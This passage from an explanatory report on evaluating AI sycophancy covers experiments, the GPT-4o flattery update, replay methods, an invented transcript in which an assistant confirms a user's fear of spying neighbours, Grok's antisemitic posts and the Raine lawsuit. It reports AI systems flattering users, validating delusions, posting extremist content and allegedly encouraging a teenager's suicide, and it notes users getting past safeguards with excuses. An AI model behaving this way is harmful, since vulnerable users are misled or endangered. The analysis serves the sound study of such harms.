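The sycophantic instruction increased the slant by 42.8 points in first replies and 30.0 points in whole conversations. Users' later messages may have made the two assistants more alike, though the difference between these increases could be due to chance.

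The bottom row of the table shows the effect on people. Although the ordinary assistant favoured each user's leaning, it brought the final choices of users with opposite leanings closer together. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted the reverse. The more sycophantic assistant removed most of this benefit, but its users ended up no further apart than people who had no chat. Counting flattering replies is therefore a poor way to measure harm to users. However, the conversations lasted at most four minutes and were about set problems, and an average over the general public could hide serious harm to a few people.

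Participants also liked the more sycophantic assistant slightly less, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found that most people preferred sycophancy. One likely reason is that Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary assistant was already sycophantic. People may also want more reassurance about a personal problem than about a savings decision.

### The GPT-4o update as a natural experiment

In a *natural experiment*, an event outside the researchers' control changes what people receive for reasons unrelated to who they are. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a good candidate. OpenAI says it began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, it changed the system prompt to limit the model's flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each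 week.

The model changed and changed back within a week, while its users stayed largely the same. If flattering replies rose with the release and fell with the withdrawal, a gradual change in the users would be unlikely to explain it. OpenAI didn't report in either of its two accounts how often such replies occurred before, during or after the update, so the size of the effect is unknown outside the company.

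Someone with the logs would still have to deal with several possible confounds.

- **The weekend.** The complete update ran without the corrective prompt only from Friday to Sunday night, when people may discuss more personal matters than on working days. Suppose 4% of replies are flattering on weekdays, 6% on ordinary weekends and 11% on that weekend. A comparison with the preceding weekdays gives an increase of 7 points, but a comparison with earlier weekends gives 5.
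- **Publicity.** Users who heard about the flattery may have sent absurd ideas to see whether ChatGPT would praise them. Opening messages would show whether requests had changed.
- **Carry-over.** After the withdrawal, the restored version continued conversations that already contained flattering replies. Looking only at new conversations reduces this problem, though stored memories could still affect them.
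- **Several changes at once.** The update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data. The comparison measures their joint effect and can't show how much came from the thumbs-up signal.

Before the release, OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time. It compared ratings, preferences and usage, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. Comparing similar groups could not reveal the update's sycophancy because OpenAI measured approval, which flattery can raise, and had no specific test for it. If OpenAI kept those conversations, scoring them for sycophancy would probably give a better estimate of the update's effect than comparing conversations from before and after the release, because both versions were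 in use at the same time.

Outsiders can sometimes study an update through what users post about it. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) describes this approach for the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, using posts in a Reddit community about AI partners. It fits what statisticians call an *interrupted time series*, which in its basic form is

outcome on day t = a + b × t + c × (1 after the release, 0 before) + d × (days since the release)

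Here b is the earlier trend, c is the sudden jump at the release and d is the change in the trend afterwards. The outcomes were the mood and topics of posts, so the results describe the community's reaction and not the model's replies. A release may also change who posts, since upset people have more reason to write. Comparisons over several months may also include unannounced changes, such as the one Kirgis and colleagues found in ChatGPT-5's endpoint between August and October.

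### Combining a small trial with replay and logs

Trials are usually too small to measure rare harms. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations with Claude. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, a trial would need about 31,000 conversations per model, and more if each participant contributed several.

*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) proposes combining three sources. A small randomised experiment shows how people fare after receiving particular replies. Replay shows which replies each model would write. A large log makes the estimates less noisy, but the comparison is valid without it.

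Let x be the context the model receives, a the model, m a reply and Y the outcome. The experiment estimates

r(x, m) = average Y among participants with context x who received reply m

The value of model a in context x is then

q(x, a) = average of r(x, m) over the replies m that model a writes when replayed at x

Averaging q(x, a) over all contexts gives the model's overall value.

Suppose the context is an opening message about the theory of primes and gravity, and the outcome is whether the user is convinced of it the next day. In the experiment, 30% of people are convinced after a flattering reply and 5% after a candid one. In replay, model A flatters 20% of the time and model B 60%. The formula gives 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10% for A and 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20% for B. If easily convinced people tend to choose B, the rates in the logs might instead be 5% for A and 30% for B. The difference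 between the models would then look two and a half times as large as it is.

Random assignment matters when the outcome is something that happens to the user. If the outcome is only whether the reply is harmful, a judge can score replayed replies without an experiment, because the user's unrecorded traits don't affect the score.

The method requires five assumptions.

1. **Random assignment.** In the experiment, chance determines the model, so the choice is unrelated to anything unrecorded about the user.
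2. **Accurate replay.** A replayed model gives each possible reply as often as it would in real use, and the experiment includes the kinds of reply that replay produces. The experiment must therefore include every model under comparison, and it reveals little about replies too rare to appear in it.
3. **Stable reactions.** The same person would react to the same reply in the same way in the experiment and in ordinary use. This could fail if people are more guarded when they know they are in a study.
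4. **Single-round generation.** Once the context and the model are fixed, the user's unrecorded state has no further influence on the reply. A product's memory must therefore be part of the recorded context.
5. **Matching contexts.** The experiment covers the same mix of contexts as the population that the evaluator wants to describe.

The model must also affect the outcome only through its reply, so participants should not see the model's name, because their trust in a brand could affect the outcome too. Under these conditions, people who receive a flattering reply in the experiment are similar on average to those who receive a candid reply in the same context, so a difference in their outcomes is due to the replies.

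Jin and Syrgkanis state that the fourth assumption generally fails in repeated or multi-round interactions. Suppose everyone in the experiment sends the same opening message to the same model, and half of them are fragile, but nobody recorded this. Fragile users keep asking for reassurance, so 80% of their conversations become flattering, compared with 20% for the others. Suppose also that 40% of fragile users and 5% of the others come to harm, whatever the assistant writes. Harm then follows 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 33% of the flattering conversations and 12% of the rest. Under the formula, flattery would appear to nearly triple the risk, although it has no effect in this example.

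If the evaluator treats the complete history before a late message as the context, the assumption is plausible for the next reply, because the model receives only recorded text. But long histories are rarely alike, and the result leaves out each model's effect on the earlier exchanges. To measure the effect over a whole conversation, the evaluator still has to compare the randomly assigned groups directly.

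Jin and Syrgkanis used news summaries and computer code, not conversations, to test ways of drawing on the log. They measured *regret*, which is how much worse the recommended model scores than the best one. With 2,000 log entries and 20 experimental results, the best method that used the log had a regret of 0.0128 on summaries, compared with 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 experimental results, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121. The researchers simulated both the logs and the experiments by resampling stored outputs, so the methods still need testing with real users.

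### Assigning a model that may cause harm

Evidence would matter most for the people researchers have most reason to protect. Cheng and colleagues chose low-stakes conflicts, and Kirk and colleagues recruited from the general public. Such trials provide little evidence about people in a delusional episode, and the fifth assumption fails if an evaluator applies the results to that group.

Safeguards reduce the risk but don't remove it. Kirk and colleagues obtained ethical approval and informed consent, gave participants a button to report harm, and offered support materials when the study ended. Participants used the button only for technical problems. Yet they estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a cold one, one more showed a pattern of wanting the AI more while liking it less. About 800 participants had a relationship-seeking model, so roughly 35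 more people would have shown this pattern. It is not a clinical diagnosis, but it would be hard to justify knowingly producing something worse in people who are already unwell. Ending a trial can also be distressing, since participants' sadness about their conversations ending rose most in the final week.

Researchers can more easily justify assigning vulnerable people at random to either an ordinary assistant or one they expect to be safer. A clinician could monitor the conversations, and the researchers could set rules in advance for stopping early. This design can show whether a change in the model helps, without giving anyone a more flattering assistant than they would otherwise use. It still exposes some participants to the ordinary assistant's faults, so it becomes harder to defend as evidence of those faults grows.

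Companies face the same question when they test updates on their customers. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an opt-in test phase before a release. Volunteers may differ from other users, but a company can still randomly assign versions among them. It would need to measure harmful replies and their effects on people as well as users' approval.

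## Working a disputed case from transcript to finding

Randomised trials estimate averages over many people, but lawsuits and news reports usually concern one person's conversations. In an invented transcript, a user has come to believe that the neighbours are spying on them. At turn 40 the user writes that a van has been outside for three days and asks, "You see it too, don't you?" The assistant replies that this can't be a coincidence and that the user should trust nobody in the building. The user's family blames the assistant, and its developer blames the user.

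An evaluator with the full transcript and access to the same model version can test both claims. The evaluator first defines a harmful reply, here any that treats the spying as real or probable, and then generates 100 replies under each of six conditions. A judge model labels the replies without being shown their conditions, and two people check a sample.

| Condition | Harmful replies out of 100 | 95% interval | Reduction from the original, in points (95% interval) |
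|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, original history | 40 | 31–50% | |
| Neutral message in place of the user's last one | 35 | 26–45% | 5 (−8 to 18) |
| Cautious replies in place of the assistant's 39 earlier ones | 8 | 4–15% | 32 (21 to 43) |
| User's last message alone, in a new conversation | 2 | 1–7% | 38 (28 to 48) |
| Second model, original history | 5 | 2–11% | 35 (24 to 45) |
| Third model, original history | 12 | 7–20% | 28 (16 to 39) |

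### What the tests at turn 40 support

The 40 harmful replies show that the original was not a fluke, but they don't explain the high rate, because the history still contains everything both parties wrote.

Replacing the user's leading question with a neutral one, such as "A van has been outside for three days. What could explain that?", lowers the count by only five. The confidence interval for the difference includes zero, so the leading question may have made no difference. Reliably telling 35% from 40% would take about 1,500 replies per condition, which is usually affordable. Even a firm result of zero would not rule out the user's influence, because the user's other 39 messages are still in the conversation.

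The user's last message almost never produces a harmful reply when sent alone in a new conversation. Something earlier in the original conversation must therefore matter, but this test can't show whether it was the user's words or the model's, because it removes both.

Replacing only the assistant's earlier replies separates the user's influence from the model's. The rate falls from 40% to 8%, even though all the user's claims about the neighbours are still in the history. This is probably because the model tends to continue a position it has already taken. The drop is the largest effect in the table from changing one party's words.

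The edit could have lowered the rate for other reasons. User messages such as "exactly, like you said" may no longer fit the replies before them. To check, the evaluator can paraphrase the original replies while keeping their endorsements. If the rate stays near 40%, editing alone is not the cause. The cautious replies also give the model 39 examples of caution to copy. Testing replies that express no view would show how much of the 32-point fall comes from removing the endorsements and how much from adding caution.

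The two other models gave far fewer harmful replies to the same conversation history, so the original model is more likely to reply harmfully to it. The difference between 5 and 12 is too small to rank the other two models. The evaluator chose this history because the original model had failed on it, so the gap may be smaller across other conversations.

The intervals cover only random variation in sampling. They do not cover errors by the judge or the effect of the evaluator's wording. Judge errors could account for both replies marked harmful in the new conversation. Testing several versions of the neutral message and the cautious replies would show how much the wording matters.

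### Going back to earlier turns

The user may have demanded agreement from the start, or the assistant may have been the first to suggest spying. By turn 40 the history reflects both parties' behaviour, so the evaluator has to branch from points before the assistant's earlier replies to find out what caused them.

The evaluator can cut the transcript at every fifth turn, sample 100 replies at each cut and look for a jump in the share that are harmful. If that share rises from 2% at turn 10 to 30% at turn 15, the evaluator can test the turns in between to find where the jump occurs, then repeat the table's comparisons there.

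Suppose this leads to turn 12, where the assistant first called the neighbours' behaviour suspicious. To measure how much that reply affected the later conversation, the evaluator continues it to turn 40 many times, keeping the reply in some runs and replacing it with a cautious one in others. A simulated user writes the user's messages, because the recorded ones no longer fit once the assistant's replies change. If 45% of the runs that keep the original reply end in a harmful reply at turn 40, compared with 5% of the runs that replace it, then the original reply raises the rate of harmful replies by 40 percentage points, provided that the simulated user reacts as the real one would have.

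Resampling at turn 12 shows whether that reply was typical. If the model calls the neighbours suspicious in 10 of 100 draws and is cautious in the rest, the chance of harm at turn 40 was 0.1 × 45% + 0.9 × 5% = 9% before the reply, and this user was unlucky. If it calls them suspicious in 95 draws, the chance was already 43%. The reply does the same damage in both cases, but in the second it reflects a consistent tendency that the developer could have found with a few tests.

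Running the other models from turn 1 with the same simulated user would answer the broader question of whether this user would have received any endorsement from a different assistant.

### Writing the finding

If the evaluator has completed only the tests at turn 40, the finding might read as follows.

> The evaluator estimated how often the assistant's next reply would treat the spying as real, given the recorded conversation up to the user's fortieth message. The model version used in that conversation did so in 40 of 100 draws (95% interval 31% to 50%). Replacing the assistant's 39 earlier replies with cautious ones, while keeping the user's messages unchanged, reduced this to 8 of 100, a drop of 32 points (21 to 43). Replacing the user's last message with a neutral one made no clear difference (5 points, −8 to 18). Two other models, given the original history, treated the spying as real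 in 5 and 12 of 100 draws. The assistant's earlier replies therefore contributed substantially to the reply at turn 40, and this model was more likely than the other two to continue from them. The tests do not show how the earlier replies arose, or whether another model would have written them. The results come from one user's conversation, selected because it contained a harmful reply, so they do not give a rate for the product's usual mix of users. The evaluator did not have the product's system prompt, its stored memories or the user's earlier conversations, and did not observe how the reply affected the user.

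The finding gives no percentage of blame, because such percentages overlap and depend on which replacements the evaluator chose. Since 32 is 80% of 40, the assistant could be called 80% responsible, but the same arithmetic would make everything before the last message 95% responsible and the last message another 13%.

### Grok's extremist posts

Outsiders have had much less evidence in public disputes. xAI blamed a faulty update, not the underlying language model, for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025. In a statement quoted at length in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company traced the problem to code "upstream" of the bot. According to a report reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the instructions described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". xAI also said that Grok had given "unethical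 or controversial opinions to engage the user", according to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts*. xAI therefore attributed the posts to both a change to the system and Grok's compliance with users.

Other explanations from the same company suggest that the model was at least partly responsible. Maginative reproduces a post of 12 July in which Musk said he had spent hours trying to solve the problem by changing the system prompt, and blamed "garbage" at the level of the foundation model. This is hard to reconcile with a cause independent of the model, although Musk may have been writing about Grok 4, which had come out three days earlier. PolitiFact reports that a reply generated by Grok attributed the problem to "an earlier model iteration". That is weak evidence, because a chatbot can produce a plausible explanation of its own output without any record of what happened.

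The timing gives xAI's account some support. According to Maginative, the update began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Sixteen hours later was 6 p.m. on the US East Coast, about when PolitiFact says Grok began disowning the posts. But the posts were also attracting attention, and more users may have come to provoke Grok as the day went on.

The public could see many of Grok's posts, the user posts that prompted them, and some of the instructions. To test xAI's explanation, an evaluator would also need the model version, the complete instructions before and after the update, and a random sample of the posts that Grok answered. If the extremist replies disappeared when the same model answered that sample without the update, xAI would be right that the update was necessary. The model might still have contributed, and testing that requires swapping in another model under the same instructions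 to see whether it refuses to praise Hitler.

xAI says it has removed the old code and restructured the system. No court or regulator appears to have published a finding on what caused these posts, so the company's statement remains the main evidence.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their lawyers at Edelson PC call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", including stored memories and heightened sycophancy, in the *First Amended Complaint*. They allege that ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods, discouraged him from letting his family see warning signs and offered to draft a suicide note.

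According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI argued in court in November 2025 that Adam's death was "not caused by ChatGPT", that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology* (Booth, 2025) reports that OpenAI attributed the death to Adam's "misuse" of the product, to the extent that anything could be called the cause. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI says he broke rules that required parental permission and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT as it was programmed to act (Carrier Management, 2025).

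The two sides are partly arguing about different questions. Whether Adam bypassed safeguards bears on why ChatGPT wrote what it did, while his earlier suicidal thoughts bear mainly on whether the replies contributed to his death. An evaluator could investigate the first question by replaying the conversations, but not the second, because nobody can observe what Adam would have done after different replies. His earlier suicidal thoughts also don't rule out that the replies contributed, since someone already at risk may be especially affected by encouragement.

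The public counts of messages don't settle either question. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* gives the complaint's figures of more than 200 flagged mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. ChatGPT's total could include warnings, and longer replies leave room for more mentions. The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* describes a Washington Post analysis that found 74 warnings against suicide, fewer than the 100 referrals OpenAI counted, but the two may have counted different things. It would be more informative to record, for each message in which Adam disclosed suicidal thoughts, whether the next reply encouraged them, discouraged them or did neither.

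The family also alleges that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced outright refusals to discuss self-harm with an instruction to stay in the conversation, and that it loosened its rules again in February 2025. According to the complaint, Adam's use then grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, and messages with self-harm language increased tenfold. The increase fits the family's explanation, but his distress may have been worsening for other reasons, and there is no comparison group. It's also unclear whether the model's behaviour changed on the same dates as the written rules.

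Testing the effect on ChatGPT's replies would require the complete, dated transcripts, the memories and system prompts in use, and the versions of GPT-4o that Adam talked to. An evaluator could then resample replies at the disputed points, replace ChatGPT's earlier replies, remove any false pretext from Adam's messages, and rerun the conversations under the older rules. OpenAI may be the only one able to run those versions of GPT-4o.

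OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December 2025, OpenAI added that the family had chosen to keep only a select portion sealed and that the court would decide what became public. Adam's father had already argued for disclosure in *Questions for the Record* (Raine, 2025), telling the US Senate that OpenAI should not be able to keep such tragedies secret.

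The case has not produced a ruling on causation. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California grouped it with 11 other cases against OpenAI and paused them all until a coordinating trial judge was assigned (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). The Raines had opposed the grouping, which OpenAI supported. In May, Edelson PC (2026) said courts were still working through threshold questions in AI lawsuits. Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI in October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

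Garcia v. Character Technologies, an earlier case, also left the law unsettled. According to Mondaq, a federal court in Florida let claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed, but the parties settled before the court ruled on the merits.

### Causal contribution and responsibility

A causal finding describes what would have happened if something had been different. Responsibility also depends on what each party could foresee and control, and on what they owed to others.

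Suppose further tests in the invented case showed that the assistant never endorses claims of spying unless the user raises them. The user's messages would then be necessary for the harmful reply, but the developer could still be responsible for it. Some people with persecution beliefs will predictably use a popular assistant, and the two other models' results show that a much lower rate of such replies was achievable. The user sincerely believed in the spies and may have contributed heavily to the reply without being at fault.

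What a developer could foresee depends on what it knew at the time. In August 2025, four months after Adam's death, OpenAI said that some safeguards might not work in longer conversations, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). The company's earlier test results would be better evidence of what it knew while he was using ChatGPT. OpenAI can argue that users agreed to its rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm, but the rule also suggests that the company anticipated such use.

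There is a serious argument against holding developers responsible for every harmful reply that a user can extract. Adults have good reasons to ask for dark fiction, discuss suicidal thoughts or explore beliefs that others find strange. Developers held to that standard would have reason to refuse many of these requests and to end conversations with distressed people who may have nobody else to talk to. A user who lies about their purpose also withholds information that the assistant needs to respond safely. OpenAI makes a related argument in a lawsuit over a mass shooting. It says it had no way of knowing the shooter's plans and was not obliged to give any warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

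The argument that the user deliberately misused the model is strongest when a competent adult understands the risk and works hard to defeat safeguards that stop most people. It is weaker when the user is a child, when illness impairs the user's judgement, or when a simple excuse is enough. An evaluator can measure part of this by trying many ordinary excuses on the model and its competitors. If most of the excuses work, the developer could probably have found the weakness before release. If the safeguards fail only after hundreds of tailored attempts, the argument is much stronger, though a court might still expect the developer to notice that many attempts.
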